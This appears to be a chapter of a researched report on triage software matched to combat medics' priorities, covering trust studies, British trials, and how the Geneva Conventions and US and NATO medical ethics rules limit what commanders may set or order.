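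Suppose two soldiers have comparable wounds. One is from the medic's own unit and lies in the open, and the other is a stranger behind a wall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model might rate treating the unit-mate first as 0.9 for affiliation and 0.2 for personal safety, and treating the stranger first as 0.1 and 0.9. A medic who scores 0.8 and 0.3 is much closer to the first option, so the matched algorithm sends them into the open. (All these numbers are invented.)

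Changing such priorities takes little work. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary language models on 62 triage scenarios, steering them with written descriptions of a person high or low in some attribute. Their best method questioned the model ten times, five with the wanted description and five with its opposite, and counted answers given under the opposite description against an option. Without steering, their most successful model chose the "high" answer about half the time. With steering, it gave the wanted answer 83 per cent of the time for high settings and 86 per cent for low ones. One of the six attributes was fairness, and a low setting meant favouring friends, one's own group or people of high status, so the same technique can make software more or less fair.

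### What the medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64 of the 75.

Medics gave higher trust ratings to algorithms whose decisions resembled their own, but the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.22 when the algorithms matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. So similarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. If both measures followed a bell curve, medics would give above-average trust to about 57 per cent of the algorithms that matched them better than average, and to 43 per cent of the rest. DARPA's preliminary targets, for a slightly different statistic, were 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second.

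The result was much clearer when medics were forced to choose. They preferred the matched algorithm to the baseline in 85 per cent of choices, which met DARPA's target for the second phase. Indifference would have given 50 per cent. Each medic made several choices, so the choices were not independent. But even if each medic counted only once, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which leaves the preference well above half.

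The correlation can be weak even when the overall preference is strong. The forced choice records which algorithm a medic prefers but not by how much, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Each choice also compares two algorithms judged by the same medic, whereas trust ratings vary because some people rate everything generously.

The odds ratio of 2.75 means that each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the matched algorithm by 2.75. After a one-unit increase, a medic who would otherwise have been undecided would choose the matched algorithm 73 per cent of the time. The ratio is easy to confuse with the odds themselves, which at 85 per cent are nearly 6 to 1. McVay and colleagues do not state how large a unit is, so the ratio shows the direction of the effect better than its practical size.

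Other work in the programme points the same way, including a journal paper titled *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025). In a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, found that agreement with the software's triage decisions raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87 per cent. McVay and colleagues also put participants through a virtual-reality emergency and report that their attribute scores predicted whom they treated first and how they handled evacuation and threats. The researchers give no figures, but the result suggests that the questions measure more than stated opinions.

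### Delegating, treating well and overruling

These results do not show that patients would do better. The experiments used cases without a right answer, so the decisions could not be scored as correct or incorrect. An algorithm can also share a medic's priorities and still misjudge wounds.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that a rational person deciding whether to delegate weighs shared values against an agent's accuracy and the range of actions open to it. For a specific task, delegating to an agent with poorly matched values can be the better choice. Suppose that priorities matter in 10 of 100 triage decisions and the other 90 depend only on assessing the wounds correctly. An algorithm that shares the medic's priorities but misjudges 9 of the 90 makes nine decisions the medic would reject. One with different priorities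 that goes against the medic in 5 of the 10 but misjudges only 2 of the 90 makes seven. If every decision matters equally, the medic should prefer the second algorithm.

The forced choice also had no option to refuse both algorithms. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave an option to refuse to 121 members of the public, who were considering AI advisers for tasks such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. Participants rejected every adviser in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38 per cent when it would act for them. If 38 per cent of medics refused and the rest split as McVay's did, only 53 per cent would hand the decision to the matched algorithm. An 85 per cent preference therefore does not mean that 85 per cent would delegate, though medics facing 20 casualties may want help more than volunteers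 at a computer do.

Park and colleagues also found that participants choosing whom to ask for advice most often picked an adviser that argued from the participants' own values but recommended the opposite course. It received 40 per cent of choices, against 31 per cent for the adviser that matched both their values and their preferred course. That advantage disappeared when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. People who keep the decision may want to be challenged, which would favour matching software less closely to a medic who only consults it.

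Readiness to overrule an algorithm is a separate question. A medic who trusts an algorithm because it decides as they would has less reason to check it, even when it has missed a wound. Explanations may not help much, since Smith and colleagues found that they raised trust mainly among people who already agreed with the software. As with the teleconsultation experts, testing readiness to overrule would require deliberate mistakes. A matched and a mismatched algorithm would each have to make the same clinical error. Neither McVay and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues report such a test.

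### The British trials

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own version in October 2025, using DARPA's equipment and methods, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to ParaData, a website on British airborne forces, the participants included medics from 16 Medical Regiment, which supports airborne troops.

Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a similar procedure. Researchers first measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These priorities included merit focus (whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first), affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life a patient might gain. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and judged whether they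 would delegate to that medic. They learned only after the exercise that it was an AI.

Hiding from participants that the decision-maker is a machine keeps their attitudes to machines out of the result. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people delegated more readily to a machine because it seemed to have no interests of its own. DARPA also originally planned to present decisions from algorithms and a human professional without labels. But a participant who imagines an experienced colleague may assume that the colleague has noticed things nobody mentioned and would answer if questioned. The trial can therefore show whether medics delegate to a decision-maker who shares their priorities, but not whether they would do so if they knew it was an algorithm.

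Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results. Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still under way, and no findings appear to have come out since.

### Whose priorities the algorithm follows

Setting an algorithm's priorities means setting its target, like choosing the blood pressure at which a pump slows down. The medic, the remote physician and the commander could each want different priorities, which would change which of the two wounded soldiers gets help first. The table uses the same invented ratings and shows the straight-line distance from each person's priorities to each option.

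| Whose priorities | Affiliation | Personal safety | Distance to treating the unit-mate | Distance to treating the stranger | Treated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic, loyal to the unit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.92 | Unit-mate |
| Remote physician, indifferent to units | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.30 | Stranger |
| Commander, who cannot spare the medic | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.40 | Stranger |

If the software uses the medic's setting, the physician and the commander would both object, for different reasons, but probably too late. A physician who joins the call ten minutes later can redirect the medic to the stranger but cannot make up the lost time. The physician may not even recognise a disagreement about priorities, because treating either soldier first looks like a reasonable clinical judgement. Kitware's system writes out reasons for its ratings, but these would help only if someone reads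 them in time.

The person who chooses the setting therefore decides most disputes in advance. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a demonstration program in which the user selects the target attribute on screen. In a field version, control of that screen would give someone more power than the right to stop any single decision.

### Matching the medic or setting one standard

The best argument for matching the software to the medic is that it then extends a judgement the unit already relies on. A medic with 15 casualties could let it handle some of them without being surprised by its decisions, and the results from the 64 medics suggest that medics would be more willing to use it. Matching also keeps the decisions closer to the person who has to answer for them. DARPA's example was a senior surgeon in charge of a combat hospital, who would probably be held responsible for an autonomous system's decisions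 there and could tune it to their own priorities beforehand.

That example is less persuasive for a junior medic, who has much narrower authority and training. Turek argues against "one-size-fits-all" values because combat changes quickly and the commander's intent changes with it. That argument supports software that the commander can adjust, not software matched to the medic.

A common standard would treat two soldiers with the same wounds alike, whichever medic reached them. Matching the software to each medic would reproduce that medic's prejudices along with their experience. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that personal biases, conscious or not, may influence a triage decision. Software that copies a bias can make it look like an impartial calculation. The legal rule that only medical urgency may decide the order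 of treatment would also rule out a high affiliation setting, even if it reflected the medic's sincere views. A medical director can examine one approved setting before deployment, much like a standing order, but could hardly examine one for every medic.

DARPA's other example points towards a common standard. Triage software for the whole force, including personnel with little medical training, would be modelled on carefully chosen experts. Someone has to choose those experts, and DARPA expected a pool of only three to five for its evaluations. Experts also disagree, and in the first phase DARPA required algorithms to match only the largest cluster within their priorities. A standard built that way would discard the minority's view on questions that supposedly have no right answer.

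The published results do not show which of the two approaches is better, because the 85 per cent preference was measured against software with no set priorities. They do not compare a medic's own setting with one shared by every medic. McVay and colleagues do report that the gap in alignment between the matched and baseline algorithms was larger than the variation in people's own scores. If medics are that similar, they might trust a single setting near the middle of their range almost as much as their own.

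A sensible division would fix some attributes centrally and leave others adjustable. Affiliation and merit should have the same setting for every medic, because a casualty's treatment should not depend on the medic's loyalties or moral opinions. The medic should be able to change the setting for whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones, because that choice depends on the terrain and on how soon help will come. The commander has a legitimate say in how much danger the medic accepts. The software should show the medic, the physician and the commander the current settings and record who changed them. A physician who knows that the software favours searching can then ask about the patients left behind.

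Another option is to give the hardest choices back to a person. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a design in which software identifies morally difficult decisions and passes them to humans, who can change the division of work at any time. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* similarly recommends that software let a person choose between options with nearly equal scores. DARPA understandably excluded systems that depend on this, because the difficult choices come when the medic is busiest. The software might prompt the medic first and apply the approved setting only if nobody answered within a few seconds, as CRUISE's backup algorithm could.

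## What a commander may and may not decide about a casualty's care

In the soldier's case, the commander wants the vehicle the soldier is lying in. The law of war largely lets commanders decide how to use the vehicle, but gives them almost no say over which casualty a medic treats first. Treatment software makes these decisions harder to separate. An order restricting radio use can stop a device that needs a remote physician's permission, and an officer can set a triage program's priorities weeks before anyone is hurt.

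### The Geneva rule on who comes first

Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) sets the basic rule: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". Rank, usefulness to the mission and the side a casualty fought on are not medical reasons. The article also forbids armies to leave the wounded "wilfully" without medical care.

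The wording covers a country's own soldiers as well as captured enemies, because article 13 applies the Convention to wounded members of any party's armed forces. Under article 7, neither the wounded nor medical staff can give up their rights under the Convention, so a soldier could not validly agree before deployment to a system that treats less seriously wounded comrades first.

Elsewhere, the drafters did allow for military needs. An army that has to abandon its wounded to the enemy must leave medical staff and supplies with them only "as far as military considerations permit". Armies must take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded, which allows an officer to decide that a rescue is impossible. The sentence on the order of treatment has no such qualification, which is a strong reason to think the drafters did not intend one.

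But article 12 covers only the order of treatment, not who gets a seat in a vehicle. NATO's guidance for its medical staff, *Military Healthcare Ethics* (2025), quotes a broader policy that makes clinical need the "principal factor" in the priority, timing and means of both care and evacuation. This policy is less strict than article 12, because it leaves room for other factors.

### What the commander controls

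Commanders decide where a unit goes, what it carries and when it may transmit. NATO also lets them remove the red cross from a medical unit to camouflage it, and limit which outsiders a military hospital accepts. Medical staff may have lawful orders not to give emergency care to local people, for example where military interference could set off violence that would do far more harm.

| Commander's decision | Possible effect on a casualty | Limit |
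|---|---|---|
| Move the unit or keep a vehicle | Later surgery | The duty to take all possible measures to collect the wounded |
| Divide blood and devices among units | The medic has none to give | Clinical need still governs who gets what the medic has |
| Impose radio silence | No remote physician | The order may not be a way of forcing staff to act unethically |
| Set rules on who may enter a hospital | A civilian has to go elsewhere | Staff should normally treat life-threatening emergencies if they have the means |

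Whether a commander may make one of these decisions depends more on whether the order singles out a patient than on whether it affects health, since any of them can lead to a death. If two casualties need the only seat in a vehicle, the commander decides whether the vehicle leaves and the medic decides who gets the seat.

The commander may therefore take the soldier's vehicle to carry ammunition to a platoon under attack, but may not give the soldier's place in it to a lightly wounded sergeant because the sergeant is more useful. A commander who takes the vehicle should leave the medic, the pump and enough batteries with the soldier so that his care can continue. The clause on abandoned wounded concerns soldiers left to the enemy, but the same reasoning applies here.

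### Protection for a medic who refuses an order

Article 12 binds states and does not cover what happens to a medic whom an officer orders to break it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers this in its article 16, reproduced in Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*. The article forbids punishing anyone for medical activities compatible with medical ethics, whoever benefits from them. It also forbids compelling people engaged in medical activities to act against medical ethics or other medical rules meant to benefit the wounded, or to withhold care that those rules require.

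The protection depends on what a person is doing, not on whether they wear the red cross. NATO's guidance does not let a fighting soldier with extra medical training wear it, but a soldier looking after the pump would still seem to be engaged in a medical activity.

Article 16 would not settle every argument about the pump. Whether more fluid will help the soldier is a clinical question, and a physician who gives mistaken advice about it is not asking the medic to do anything unethical. The article matters more if an officer with no clinical reason orders the medic to turn down the flow and save fluid for a more useful soldier.

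The Protocol does not bind every army. The United Kingdom ratified it in 1998. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), a chapter of a US Army field manual, notes that the United States is not a party, though its partners often are. The US military's review explains part of the American resistance. According to Air University, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, found article 16 unacceptable to the extent that it limited how governments arrange care for enemy fighters. They also feared that it would give medical staff a new defence at courts-martial.

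The Joint Chiefs had no such objection to article 10, which forbids treating the wounded differently on any but medical grounds. Defense Department lawyers wrote in 1986 that this rule was already customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. So the United States accepts the rule about patients but has resisted the matching protection for medics.

Customary law may also provide that protection. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* cites a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which lists the bans on punishing and compelling medical staff as customary rules in both international and civil wars. NATO agrees that several of the Protocol's articles bind every nation, but the passage that says so does not list them. Given the Joint Chiefs' objection, an American medic could not count on a court-martial accepting the argument from customary law.

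### How an American medic can object

*Medical Ethics in the Military Health System* (2017), a Defense Department instruction last changed, for administrative reasons, in May 2025, sets separate rules for US medical staff. It forbids discrimination by rank, among other grounds. It calls responsibility to the patient "a primary responsibility" but allows that military necessity may, in extraordinary circumstances, require "additional considerations and ethical consultation". The passage does not give the decision to the commander in those circumstances.

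The instruction requires the services to tell medical staff how to express dissent, ask for an ethics consultation or request recusal from a procedure they find ethically objectionable. The services must also support staff in advising commanders directly on medical ethics. Deployed staff can send questions to trained ethics consultants through an online portal.

Protection from retaliation is weaker. The armed forces will accommodate a clinician's conscience when a professional code of ethics supports it, unless doing so could harm readiness, unit cohesion or good order. The ban on punishing the clinician for expressing such beliefs holds only "in so far as practicable", and military criminal law still applies. A commander could argue that almost any refusal near the front affects readiness.

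These routes suit a hospital better than the back of a vehicle. A portal is no use to a medic with five minutes to decide, and recusal requires a colleague who can take over. If the only medic steps back from a closed-loop pump, the pump continues the treatment the medic objected to, with no one monitoring it.

The Navy also requires fleet units to send requests for the Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's central ethics committee up the operational chain of command, under the bureau's *Medical Ethics* (2026), issued in June. A corpsman, the Navy's equivalent of a medic, who thinks the captain's order is wrong would need that chain, which may include the captain, to forward the question. The committee's advice is not binding, and "the final decision in healthcare delivery rests with the treating provider".

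That sentence would help the soldier's medic more than any committee could, if the medic counts as the treating provider, a term the instruction does not define. If a remote physician were adjusting the pump over the network, both the medic and the physician could claim to be the treating provider.

NATO takes a firmer line than either American document. It says healthcare staff should never be in a situation where they cannot follow their conscience, and tells them to challenge and report pressure to act unethically. Commanders must help them meet their legal obligations. The most practical American provision may be that staff deploying to the same place should train together with their commanders beforehand whenever practicable. This would let commanders and medics discuss questions such as who may stop a pump before they have a casualty to treat.

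### The captain of a merchant ship

On a merchant ship, fewer people hold these powers. Most cargo ships carry no doctor, so a crew member with medical training looks after the sick. Under the Maritime Labour Convention, countries must ensure that ships can get free medical advice by radio or satellite at any hour. A doctor ashore can recommend a drug or a diversion to the nearest port, but the captain decides whether to divert.

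The arrangement resembles the US military's teleconsultation line. A captain who is also in charge of treatment doesn't have to argue with a medic about it, but then nobody else on board has separate authority to object if the captain plays down a sailor's chest pain to avoid a two-day delay.

A ship's captain is under pressure from the owner's schedule rather than a military mission. The international convention on safety at sea forbids owners to stop a captain from making a decision the captain thinks necessary to save life. Article 16 protects a medic in a similar way, but the convention protects the person who controls the vehicle. On a ship that carried a treatment device, the shore doctor could likewise advise on its settings while the captain decided on the route. Whoever sits with the patient should still be able to stop the device without finding the captain first.

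### Treatments a commander requires

Commanders do sometimes order treatment for whole units. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military expected Iraq to use nerve gas and directed its personnel to take pyridostigmine bromide as protection, a use the FDA had not yet approved. The decision was partly for the soldiers' benefit and partly for the mission, since each casualty would also take other soldiers out of the fight.

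American rules treat an unapproved use of a drug differently when a command requires it than when a clinician chooses it. Doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes, and usually no special regulation applies. But according to an appendix to the Joint Trauma System's telemedicine guideline, when a command requires an unapproved use, federal law can bring it under the FDA's rules for investigational drugs, which also cover clinical trials. Including a drug in a military guideline does not count as requiring it, because the guideline only informs the clinician, who decides within the relationship with the patient.

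This distinction exists because a clinician choosing a drug can consider one patient's allergies, wounds and wishes, while a commander who requires it for a thousand people decides without examining any of them. Those subordinates would also find it hard to refuse.

FDA has separate rules for experimental devices, but the same distinction helps with a pump. Issuing pumps to a unit is a supply decision. Permitting medics to use them, with a medical officer's approval, leaves the choice for each patient to the medic. Requiring a pump for every casualty in shock replaces the medic's choice with the commander's and should get the same scrutiny as requiring a drug. An order not to use the override would go furthest, because it would stop the medic from acting on anything the sensors miss.

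### Radio silence that cuts off the physician

An order to stop transmitting, so as not to reveal a position, is an ordinary command decision. NATO lists "emissions control" among the conditions that may interrupt medical care. The Joint Trauma System tells medics not to delay a consultation unless the operational situation demands it, and it expects such situations to be extremely rare. That expectation is more realistic for a clinic at a large base than for a patrol near enemy drones.

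The commander should decide whether to call a specialist, because the signal could endanger people who are not the medic's patients. The commander should first ask the medic how much the call would help, since the medic can estimate the benefit and the commander the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the call would raise a casualty's chance of survival by ten percentage points and that 30 other soldiers share the position. Transmitting would then lose more lives than it saves, on average, if it added more than a 1-in-300 chance of death for each of those soldiers.

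The effect on the casualty then depends on the device. As in any loss of contact, a medic who uses the teleconsultation line may still treat and PACC-MAN would continue, but with iMEDCAP's box the order could stop the treatment altogether. The commander would then have made a clinical decision unintentionally, and perhaps unknowingly.

Before it deploys, the unit should find out which of its devices depend on a transmission, including pumps that read a wireless sensor. If radio silence is coming, the commander can warn the medic a few minutes ahead, which is enough time to get a physician's conditional instructions.

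None of this makes the order unlawful under article 16, because the medic is still free to give whatever care is possible. It would be different if a commander imposed silence to keep the medic from getting a second opinion on one of the commander's own orders.

### Blood for those who can fight again

Some military writers have recently proposed that in large wars, the casualties who can return to duty soonest should get care before the most urgent. Wiggins (2026), in a paper from an ethics symposium at the US Army's staff college, describes these proposals, which have names such as "reverse triage" and "tactical triage". Supporters argue that winning as quickly as possible heals the most people.

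Penicillin is the standard example from the Second World War. US forces in North Africa had too little for everyone, and by the usual account they gave it to soldiers with venereal disease ahead of men with battle wounds, some of whom might die without it. The soldiers with venereal disease could soon return to the front, and most of the wounded could not, even with the drug. The decision came about six years before the 1949 Convention, and it would be very hard to defend under article 12, because an infection that is not life-threatening is less urgent than a wound that may be fatal.

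In *Caring for Compatriots*, Gross argues that military necessity can sometimes override medical need on the battlefield. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* goes further, holding that the rules of mass-casualty triage oblige staff to return their own soldiers to battle before treating more critically wounded patients, friend or enemy. This obligation is difficult to reconcile with the text of article 12. Much depends on how "military necessity" is defined. Under a common definition, it covers only means that international law does not forbid, so it could not excuse breaking the Convention. Gross finds this definition unsatisfactory, partly because it ignores why a war is being fought.

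The best argument for treating the lightly wounded first concerns a unit about to lose its position. If doing so lets the unit hold, fewer people may die overall, including among the badly wounded. But this depends on a forecast of the battle that nobody can check at the time and that a commander under pressure may get wrong. Soldiers who learn that they will be treated last if severely wounded may also take fewer risks, which would weaken the unit. US Army planning doctrine in the 1990s ranked returning soldiers to duty last of six priorities, well behind saving lives.

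Reserving blood can be legitimate for other reasons. Suppose a medical post has four units of blood left. Giving them to a casualty who needs all four would raise his chance of survival from 20 to 60 per cent, an expected gain of 0.4 lives. If an attack comes before the next delivery, the same units could treat two casualties and raise each one's chance from 40 to 90 per cent, an expected gain of one life. Holding the blood back then saves more lives on average if the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent.

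The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what a commander can properly contribute. The commander supplies the chance of an attack and the time of the next delivery, and the clinician supplies the survival estimates. Nobody's fitness to fight is a factor. If the calculation counted soldiers returned to duty instead of lives saved, it would be reverse triage.

Withholding available blood from a dying casualty is troubling even when the aim is to save more lives, because his need is certain and the later casualties are only probable. A medical post should therefore require good evidence that an attack is coming before it reserves blood, and should release the blood as soon as the forecast improves. Commanders have more freedom earlier, when they decide how many units of blood each post receives.

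### Who may call a casualty "expectant"

Casualties in the expectant category have wounds so severe that they would probably die even with the best care, and staff put others ahead of them when resources are short. NATO's 1988 handbook on war surgery gave the job of sorting casualties to the receiving surgeon, as triage officer, and warned that using the expectant category takes experience. It also insisted that staff must not abandon these casualties and should make sure they have pain relief and somebody to attend them. This fits the Convention's ban on wilfully leaving the wounded without care.

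Under NATO's 2025 guidance, "medical commanders" may declare a mass-casualty situation before casualties are sorted, if the actual or expected number exceeds what the local medical service can handle. Staff then try to treat as many people as possible instead of starting with the worst injured. A medical commander leads a medical unit and is not the mission commander who wants the vehicle. The mission commander's forecast may affect whether the medical commander declares the situation, but it should not determine which casualties are beyond help.

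This approach is somewhat hard to reconcile with article 12, because the most badly injured patient is in one sense the most urgent. The usual answer is that a patient's chance of benefiting from treatment is itself a medical reason. That is convincing for a casualty whom no surgeon could save, but less convincing for one who would live if nobody else needed the operating table.

*Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* uses the term "ex-post triage" for stopping one patient's intensive care to treat a newcomer. A medic whose only pump was in use would face this choice if a second soldier arrived with better prospects. Moving the pump could be right, but the first soldier may deteriorate quickly without it, especially if it has been giving him a drug that maintains his blood pressure.

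Software could make it dangerously easy to label casualties expectant. A program that estimates survival might apply the label because of a loose sensor. If staff then hold back treatment and the casualty dies, the record will appear to confirm the estimate, and developers who train the next version on such records will reinforce the mistake. The program could still usefully prompt a clinician to look at someone again. San Diego County reserves most pronouncements of death for a physician, and a label that may lead to a death should require at least a named clinician's decision. The label should also expire when more staff, blood or vehicles arrive, so that somebody has to reassess the patient.

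### Setting a device's priorities in advance

The In the Moment experiments showed that people can tune triage software to particular priorities, and a commander might want to do the tuning. Article 12 governs the order in which casualties receive treatment, whenever somebody decides it. It therefore applies to settings chosen before deployment, even though choosing them can feel like ordinary planning because no patient exists yet. If an officer could not lawfully tell a medic to follow a priority, the officer cannot lawfully set it in the software either.

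Suppose a program scores each casualty by adding his urgency, from 0 to 1, to a weight times his expected speed of return to duty. A soldier with a chest wound scores 0.9 for urgency and 0 for return, and one with a cut hand scores 0.3 for urgency and 1 for return. The program ranks the chest wound first at a weight of 0 but the cut hand first at any weight above 0.6.

A small weight for quick return to duty, say 0.05, would change the order of treatment only between casualties of almost equal urgency. The wording of article 12 excludes even that, because a quick return is not a medical reason. Treating tied casualties in order of arrival, or by lot, avoids favouring anyone for their usefulness.

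Two kinds of command instruction can lawfully go into the software. A commander may restrict where the medic goes, because movement under fire is a command matter. The software should use that restriction only to determine which casualties the medic can reach, and rank those by medical need alone. The commander may also set rules on which outsiders a hospital accepts for routine care. But if the software applied those rules to emergencies, it could turn away people whom staff would normally treat under NATO policy.

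A preset priority also weakens the protection of article 16, which depends on a person who can refuse. A medic can object to a bad order given aloud, but if the order is a setting, the medic may see only a ranked list that looks like clinical advice. The unit's medical officer should therefore approve the settings in writing before they are used, and be free to reject them. DoD's requirement that staff can advise commanders directly gives an American medical officer a basis for insisting on this.

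The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not cover treatment devices, so the authority to overrule them has to come from medical rules. The Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's June 2026 instruction does not mention software, but it leaves the final decision to the treating provider, which would naturally include rejecting a program's ranking. A commander who ordered medics to follow the ranking regardless would be taking that decision away from them. In a country bound by Protocol I, the order would also be unlawful whenever following the ranking would violate medical ethics.
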